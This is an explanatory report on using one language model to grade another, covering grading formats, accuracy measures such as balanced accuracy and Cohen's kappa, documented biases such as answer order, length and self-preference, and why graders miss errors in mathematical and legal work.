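# Using one language model to grade another: where it works, where it fails, and why mathematical proofs are hard to grade

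## What it means for one language model to grade another

A large language model is a program that takes some text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and it answers a question by predicting one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. Grading with such a model means giving it an answer, usually one that another model wrote, and asking whether the answer is right or how good it is. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by rules, criteria or preferences fixed beforehand. Researchers call the grading model a judge, a verifier or an autograder. In this report, "grader" covers all three, and "candidate answer" means the answer being graded.

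People can do this work, and researchers still test graders against human judgement, but there is far too much of it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of graders, describes human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". For *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 graders within five weeks. At one minute per verdict, a person would need about 9,000 hours, more than four years of full-time work, and a mathematician needs much longer than a minute to grade a long proof.

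Automatic scoring is older than language-model graders. BLEU, a score made for machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that a candidate shares with a reference text. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this goes wrong. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence shares the phrase "people like" with the reference, while the right one shares only "cars". Ideally, a check accepts every correct answer, however worded, and rejects every wrong one, however well it reads, but counting shared words fails at both.

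The problem grew as models began to word their answers more freely. In *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (2024), LongT5, which produced few new sentences of its own, got favourable word-overlap scores, but for the longer and more varied answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, those scores diverged from human judgement. Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing numerical representations of each token in its context instead of the words themselves. This handles paraphrase better, but it still measures closeness to a reference text, so it can miss an error in a proof that differs from a correct one by a single sign.

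### One grading call, step by step

The grading model receives a prompt that normally contains instructions, the question, the candidate answer and the format for the verdict. Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must give a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets.

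Prompts for proofs are narrower. In one prompt from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), a solution is correct only if it is logically sound and reaches the correct final answer. The grader must give detailed reasoning and end with a single boxed word, CORRECT or INCORRECT. With the prompt in *RefGrader* (2025), the grader instead gives a score from 0 to 7, where 0 means no progress, 4 substantial progress, 5 one small flaw, 6 negligible issues and 7 a perfect proof. Anyone who needs a yes or no from such a scale has to decide whether a 6 passes. In their main analysis, Naik and colleagues counted only a 7 from the human markers as correct on two of their three datasets, and they ran an alternative in which a 6 also passed.

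The model then writes its reasoning and its verdict, usually in that order. Because each token depends on the text before it, reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Reasoning first does not always help, though. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models score answers with and without a brief explanation, and the models did better without it in 30 of 40 comparisons. They suggest that writing an explanation commits the model to one line of argument and removes its initial uncertainty. The four models all date from 2024 and the task was to pick the better of two responses, so the result is weak evidence about a current model checking a proof.

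Last, a program has to extract the verdict from the model's output. The simplest way is to search for a fixed phrase, but this fails when the model words its verdict differently. Gu and colleagues point out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing, yet a simple rule may not recognize both. Developers can prevent this by restricting the model, token by token, to outputs that fit a set format.

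Another way is to look at the probabilities from which the model picks its verdict. For a yes/no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. If YES has 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the result is 0.75, whereas the model would print only "yes". For a numerical score, one can average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A grader that puts 0.5 on a score of 7, 0.4 on 8 and 0.1 on 9 would print 7, but its average is 7.6. Wang and colleagues found the average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

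Averaging over the possible next tokens works only if each score is a single token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a grader that scored answers from 0 to 100, and a test before the experiment showed that it wrote its scores digit by digit. With averaging, a score of 85 would have come out as 8, and every answer would have fallen below the study's threshold without any error message. The researchers forced a fixed output format instead, but the scores then came back as round numbers.

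### Three formats

The question "Why is the sum of two odd numbers always even?" might receive two answers. The algebraic answer represents the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and shows that their sum is 2(a + b + 1). The answer by examples gives 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and states that the pattern continues. Everything in the answer by examples is true, but it doesn't prove that the sum is even for every pair of odd numbers.

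In single-answer grading, the model receives the question and one candidate answer, and returns either a score or a pass/fail verdict. It might give the algebraic answer 10 out of 10 and the answer by examples 3. This takes one call per answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that this method can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when a different model does the grading.

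In pairwise comparison, the model receives two candidates and chooses the better one or declares a tie. In this example, it should choose the algebraic answer. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (10 make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), so comparing every pair soon takes a lot of computation. A comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is correct, because the model could still choose one of two answers that both rely on examples.

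Reference-guided grading gives the grader a reference solution, one known to be correct. Suppose it reads, "An odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2; two such remainders make 2, so nothing is left over." The algebraic answer shares almost no words with this, but the grader must still recognise it as correct. Zheng and colleagues use reference solutions both when scoring one answer and when comparing two, so a reference can be added to either format. A marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on a particular problem, can also be added. Blind grading means that the grader sees only the problem and the candidate answer.

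### Measuring a model and training one

Developers use the verdicts in two ways. The first is to measure a model. They have it answer a set of questions, pass the answers to the grader and report the share the grader accepts. This doesn't change the model being tested. The grader's mistakes distort the reported share, but people can check it against a sample of human verdicts and partly correct it.

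To train a model, developers feed the grader's verdicts back into it. They may train only on the answers the grader approved, or they may treat the score as a reward and adjust the model so that highly scored answers become more likely. Either way, the grader's mistakes affect what the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks used for training, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected over language, formatting or notation. Fixed rules made those rejections, but training on a language model's mistaken rejections would also discourage correct answers. When a grader accepts a wrong answer, training rewards the flaw, and the model may then produce more of it. A grader that is good enough to rank two models can therefore be too inaccurate to train one.

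### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader that only accepts or rejects can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer (a false pass) or rejecting a correct one (a false fail). The usual measures combine these errors differently, and an invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. In the example, experts have marked 100 proofs, 30 as correct and 70 as wrong. Grader A rejects every proof. Grader B accepts 24 of the 30 correct proofs and 7 of the 70 wrong ones.

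| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Wrong proofs rejected | 70 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| False fails | 30 | 6 |
| False passes | 0 | 7 |
| Agreement with the experts | 70% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.69 |

Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the experts'. For grader B that is (24 + 63) / 100 = 87%. Grader A gets 70% without checking any proofs, because most of them are wrong.

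Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Grader A gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss, and grader B gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. The experts pass 30% of the proofs and grader B passes 31%. They would both pass a proof by chance with probability 0.30 × 0.31 = 0.093 and both fail it with probability 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.483, so chance agreement is 0.576. Grader B's observed agreement is 0.87, so its kappa is (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.69. For grader A, chance agreement is 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, which equals its observed agreement,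 so its kappa is 0.

Some real graders behave like Grader A. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check work on particular tasks. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything they were given, good or bad, and these programs produced more than 93% of all false fails. The benchmark rescales balanced accuracy so that a program that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

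Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this is the right measure for anyone who wants to compare models, and they have a short derivation to back it. If a model truly gets a share x of its answers right, the grader will report

measured share = (share of correct answers accepted) × x + (share of wrong answers accepted) × (1 − x).

With grader B, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 31%. This is close to the true rate only because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel out. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 52%, so the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 21. The measured gap is 0.7 times the true gap, and 0.7 is the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts (0.8 − 0.1). Balanced accuracy is a rescaling of that factor, so a grader with higher balanced accuracy preserves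 more of the true gap. This assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on both models' answers, which would have to be checked.

Collot and colleagues are less enthusiastic about kappa because it depends on the mix of answers as well as on the grader. If only 50 of 1,000 proofs were correct and grader B kept the same error rates, its balanced accuracy would still be 85%, but its kappa would drop to about 0.39. They add that correcting for chance has no purpose when the truth is known. Often, however, only human opinions are available for comparison. Kappa is useful in those cases, provided one also knows how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each grader's kappa with the kappas for all ten pairs of five human experts.

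The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts. The best grader agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

Self-consistency, which can be measured without experts, is how often a grader gives the same verdict when asked again about the same answer. Naik and colleagues ask three times and count the proofs on which all three verdicts match, while Norman and colleagues count the individual verdicts that match the majority. A proof that gets two passes and a fail would score zero by the first count and two thirds by the second, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Low self-consistency is a bad sign, but high self-consistency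 is little evidence that a grader is good, since Grader A would score 100%.

Papers on grading use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), a false positive is a flawed proof that the grader accepted. Naik and colleagues call the same mistake a false negative, as does *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention, but a "false negative rate" of 20% can mean that a grader rejects a fifth of the correct proofs or that it accepts a fifth of the flawed ones. From here on, this report uses "false pass" for a wrong answer accepted and "false fail" for a correct answer rejected, whichever term the original paper uses.

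## Open-ended answers: agreement with people and known biases

Many questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer. If two models each write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, the better post is the one readers prefer, so the grader has to predict that preference. Language-model graders do this well, and the evidence begins with Zheng and colleagues in 2023.

Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, coding and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. After writing the Hawaii post, for instance, the model has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compared the same answers. When both named a winner, GPT-4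 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time.

These figures exclude ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

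A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person independently picks the majority's favourite 90% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, whereas a grader that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with each person in 90%. So the rate of agreement between people is not an upper limit for a grader, and exceeding it doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than the experts.

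Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models being compared. It was about 70% when they were close and nearly 100% when they were far apart. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

### The order of the answers

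In a pairwise comparison, the grader's verdict may depend on which answer it reads first. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data or the left-to-right design of language models causes this, but they left the question open. To measure the effect, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked graders to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, and in 75% it favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the two answers were often about equally good.

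The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the answers, and to declare a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of gradings, and it hides any real preference too slight to outweigh the order effect. Less information is lost if the grader also reports how much better one answer is. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, uses these scores to separate the real difference between the answers from the effect of order. If the grader favours answer A by 3 points when A comes first and by 1 point when A comes second, the average, 2, estimates the real difference, and half the gap, 1, estimates the effect of order.

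Several studies have counted how often a swap changes the verdict. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used news summaries. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used general chatbot questions and four families of downloadable models from 2024. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested newer models on answers that contain advertising.

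| Grader | Verdicts that changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 25% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 together | 55% | Awuni and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 21–28% | *LLMAdBench* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27–28% | *LLMAdBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30–32% | *LLMAdBench* |

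Random guessing alone can't produce a conflict rate above 50%. If a grader ignores order and picks a given answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The 55% rate in Awuni and colleagues' study therefore means that order swayed the verdicts, and these graders did choose the first answer 78% of the time.

The newer models are far steadier than Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, but not clearly steadier than GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and *LLMAdBench* also counts a change from a win to a tie.

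The direction of the bias varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons of summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. Order affected only 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's comparisons, and its lean towards the second position was much weaker. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction worked out for a model on one task may therefore increase its bias on another, so it is safer to run every comparison in both orders.

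A grader that declares a tie between two identical answers may still be influenced by their order when the answers differ. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), recent Claude and DeepSeek graders always declared ties between identical answers, but the order of the answers affected their verdicts when one answer displayed citations. Zheng and colleagues' graders also passed the identical-answer test in 2023.

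### Length

A longer answer usually looks more detailed, and grading prompts often ask for detail, so a grader can mistake length for quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 9% (two of the 23).

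Plain repetition had thus largely stopped working on the best grader by 2023, but longer answers still score better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared in the list. Some of this gain may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete, and the doctors' own review of the answers is unfinished. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

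Length-controlled scoring, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced, is the usual remedy. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a grader compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to the grader's verdicts. In simplified form:

log-odds of a win = effect of the model + effect of the question + effect of the length difference.

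The method then sets the length term to zero and converts the result back into a win rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of about 0.4, and the regression attributes 0.3 of that to longer answers. The remaining 0.1 corresponds to a win rate of 52.5%. On the real benchmark, this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard from 0.93 to 0.98. It adjusts only a model's average, not individual verdicts. It may also remove credit that a longer answer earned by being more complete.

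### A model's own text

Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between their own news summaries and those of other models or people. For every pair of models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%. This indicates bias without the need for human verdicts, because if GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for example, each prefer their own summaries to the other's 60% of the time, at least one of them must be overrating its own.

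GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models' preference for that text increased as their recognition improved. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

Answer quality makes self-preference hard to measure, because a model that writes the best answers ought to prefer them. Even when its answer is wrong, a model may choose it because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more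 often than it chose other models' wrong answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B chose its own 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it chose other models'.

Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies this way and found that the grader's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured. The effect vanished on Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own weaker summaries less often than other models' weaker summaries. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the estimates shrank because the measurements improved, and the drop is not evidence that newer graders are fairer.

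Ansari and colleagues tested eight current models as graders, and each ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because all the graders rank the same answer, its quality can't explain the gap, but the comparison treats the other graders as the standard, and they could be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives more weight than the others to citing sources, for example, it will write answers with more sources and rank them higher without favouring them for being its own. The doctors' review should help settle which graders are closer to the truth.

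Familiar wording probably explains part of graders' preference for text from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues excluded each grader's own text and still found that graders gave text from their family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than outside graders did. Graders assigned about twice as much probability to each token of same-family text as to a token from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family preference by 61%.

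Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without differences in wording. Ten recent models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Self-preference was a negligible 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and excluded two graders that gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But a selection scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, regardless of which model had made it.

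Hiding authorship is therefore sensible, but it can't remove a preference for familiar wording. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the bias was slightly larger with the names hidden. It is better to use a grader from another developer, or a panel of several, and to check whether the result holds with a different grader. *AgentLens* compared coding agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using each model in turn as the grader. Switching graders changed the average score by about 4% of the full range, and both graders preferred the GPT-5.5 agent. A shift that small matters mainly when two systems are nearly equal, as they often are near the top of a leaderboard.

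### Grading against a known answer

All of these biases can affect grades more when the grader has nothing to check an answer against. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) graded a very large number of answers to factual and medical questions against known correct answers. The prompt presented GPT-4o as a teacher grading a quiz and included the question, the model's answer, the correct answer and a typical wrong one. An answer passed if any part of it matched the correct one, so a long reply that eventually reached the right fact was marked correct.

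Two of the researchers marked 235 of the answers by the same rules. GPT-4o was a good grader, agreeing with one of them 90.2% of the time (kappa 0.81) and with the other 86.0% (kappa 0.73), but the two people agreed with each other more often, 95.7% of the time. GPT-4o's errors could still matter, because the study's main finding was an average rise of 7.4 percentage points in wrong answers after training for warmth. That estimate is sound only if the grader treats warm and plain answers alike.

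GPT-4o did far worse at grading a legal exam, even when given the correct analysis. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment on an invented case. The official examiners marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria drawn from the examiners' documents. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

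| Script by | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners, use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o and the examiners disagreed more about substance than about language and style, where GPT-4o gave every script 8 points out of 10 and the examiners gave 7, 7 and 3. The examiners found provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, and reasoning that contradicted itself. GPT-4o overlooked most of these errors. Three scripts and one 2024 grader can't show how well a current model would do. But GPT-4o had marked the quiz well, and it had the correct answer both times, so the difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap in its performance. For the quiz, it only had to find one fact in a piece of text. Marking a judgment requires checking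 whether each cited law applies and whether each conclusion follows. Polished prose can hide such errors, and even the examiners at first took the scripts for sound legal work.

When a grader is meant to predict which blog post people prefer, their votes are the right standard. But votes are only evidence of whether an answer is correct, and people and graders can share a weakness for confident, well-organised mistakes. Zheng and colleagues' data show that a model can improve greatly on a measure of preference while gaining little knowledge. Training the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as the grader, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%.

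*JudgeBench* (2024) tested correctness directly, using pairs of answers in which only one was right. GPT-4o chose correctly 56.6% of the time, little better than chance, even though it was prompted to work out its own answer first. MT-Bench's small mathematics test had shown a similar weakness a year earlier.

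## Why graders fail on tasks that look simple

For that mathematics test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers of two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten basic questions. GPT-4 graded each pair in both orders, which made 20 gradings, and a grading counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. One question was how much 5 books at $20, 3 at $30 and 2 at $45 cost in total. The correct answer is $280, but one model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but then wrote that they add up to $295 and called that answer correct. It answered $280 when the prompt contained only the question.

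The researchers tried two other prompts on the same questions.

| What GPT-4 did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compared the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the question first, then compared | 6 of 20 |
| Compared the answers with its own, which it had written in a separate call | 3 of 20 |

When GPT-4 solved the question first, the candidate answers were already in its prompt, and it often repeated their mistakes in its own working. A wrong total in the prompt can make the same wrong total more likely in the output. Solving the question in a separate call avoids this because the candidate answers aren't in that prompt. With so few gradings, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could be chance, but the drop from 14 to 3 is less likely to be.

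The same thing happened with a logic question in which oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. Both candidates wrongly answered that bananas can't be the most expensive fruit. GPT-4 rated both answers as accurate, though it answered the question correctly on its own.

### When the grader doesn't know the answer

A grader's own answer is a useful reference only if it is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

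To see how much this matters, they combined those 40 questions, with corrected references, with 160 new ones by financial professionals. A typical new question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, failing it if any part was wrong. Five of the six models then graded the answers. Because people had also marked the graders' own attempts, the researchers could separate the questions a grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the human verdicts:

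| Reference in the prompt | Grading one answer, question GPT-4o got right | Grading one answer, question it got wrong | Choosing between two, question it got right | Choosing between two, question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A person's correct answer | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which probably differs between the two sets of questions. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, it graded single answers little better than chance. Seeing a correct reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81, but seeing its own wrong answer didn't help. With a correct reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o could without one.

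The reference has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' overall kappa was 0.69 with a reference written by a person and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. It fell to 0.46 with no reference and to 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to contain a mistake. An unchecked reference can therefore be worse than none.

GPT-4o's kappa was just 0.46 when it graded single answers to questions it had solved, so not knowing the answer can't be the only cause of failure. The strict marking may partly explain the low kappa, because a response with the right final number failed if it contained any other error.

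Researchers disagree about how closely a model's ability to solve problems is related to its ability to grade answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites Tan and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between the two abilities, and Zeng and colleagues, who argued that they need not match. Both can be right, because models that solve more problems may grade better on average and still misgrade answers to some problems they can solve, as GPT-4 did with the books.

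The link causes the most trouble when developers test a new model that may be better than any available grader. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can more than halve the number of human verdicts needed.

### Leaning towards approval

Some graders accept nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Feedback was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Experts spent about 200 hours marking the feedback from six models, and 14 models graded the same feedback. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

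Suppose such a grader passes exactly 96% of correct answers and fails exactly 25% of wrong ones. Given 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, it passes, on average, 48 of the correct ones and 37.5 of the wrong ones. Only 56% of the answers it passes are correct, compared with 50% before grading, so a pass is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. A fail is stronger evidence that an answer is wrong, since 12.5 of the 14.5 answers it fails, or 86%, are wrong.

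The problem is hard to see in raw agreement because only about 7.5% of the feedback in the study was invalid. With that mix, the same grader would agree with the experts 91% of the time, while a grader that approved everything would agree 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid items (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its balanced accuracy is about 69%, compared with about 60% for the grader in the example. But its agreement would be only 82%, so anyone choosing a grader by agreement would have picked one of the worse ones.

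A grader may pass most wrong answers because it is biased towards approval or because it looks hard for errors and misses them, so a high pass rate alone doesn't prove bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures suggest that both bias and the ability to find errors matter. It rejected more of both the valid and the invalid feedback, as a stricter grader would, but its higher balanced accuracy means it was also better at telling them apart.

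*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on a task that leaves little room for either problem. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and the graders were given the correct answers. People almost always agreed on the verdicts. Their agreement with the majority verdict was 0.96 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The best of the 13 automated graders, two of which were simple text-matching rules, reached 0.88.

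To estimate leniency, the researchers assumed that a grader gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses, passing the answer with a second probability. They estimated these probabilities at 0.87 and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, which would therefore pass 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and fail 4% of correct ones (0.13 × 0.31). For Llama 2 70B the estimates were 0.66 and 0.99, so it would pass 34% of wrong answers and fail almost no correct ones. But JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for grading, tended to fail answers when guessing, passing only 19% of them.

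Part of this leniency concerns how complete an answer has to be. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of incomplete answers. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counted as wrong because it didn't specify which Edward, Mary and Elizabeth were meant. A reasonable person might pass that answer, but some graders, notably Llama 2 70B, also passed many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". The researchers suspect that such a grader may have evaluated the reference answer by mistake.

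### Fluent answers from stronger models

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether graders are influenced by how well an answer reads. Each grader was given two worked solutions to a mathematics problem and had to decide whether both, only the first, only the second or neither was right. Llama 3.1 70B, the best grader overall, was right 90% of the time on grade-school problems, 74% on multiple-choice algebra and 61% on competition problems. The leading graders were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and were least accurate when both were wrong.

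When only one solution was correct, the graders' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but often fell below 20% when the weaker model was right, because the graders were picking the stronger model's wrong answers. Random verdicts would have been right 25% of the time.

The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from sequences of parts of speech (such as a noun followed by a verb), which contain none of the mathematics. These classifiers predicted 69–73% of the verdicts correctly, and classifiers that used word frequencies did slightly better.

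This suggests, but doesn't prove, that style caused the verdicts. Better models tend to write differently and to be right more often, so style would predict a perfect grader's verdicts too. A classifier can also score well by always predicting the most common verdict. And when only the weaker model solves a problem, strong models, including the grader, may tend to make the same mistake on it.

A grader's preference for stronger models does little harm when the aim is to rank the models. The large graders consistently chose more answers from the better model of each pair. They were much less useful for picking the right answer to a given problem. At best, the answers they chose were on average 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the better model's own answers. Having the grader solve the problem itself, then taking a majority vote among its answer and the two models' answers, worked at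 least as well on average.

### Is checking easier than solving?

A language model may make mistakes when grading an answer, even if checking the answer takes much less computation than finding it. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has examples of this difference. In graph colouring, the task is to colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at the two ends of each connection. Such examples seem to support the common expectation that grading is easier than solving, but they assume that the checker follows the procedure without mistakes.

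In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on four puzzles: graph colouring, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24), Blocksworld (finding a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same puzzle with its words disguised). GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in a separate call. If it found fault, it tried again with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's check with a program that is always right and told GPT-4 only whether its solution had passed.

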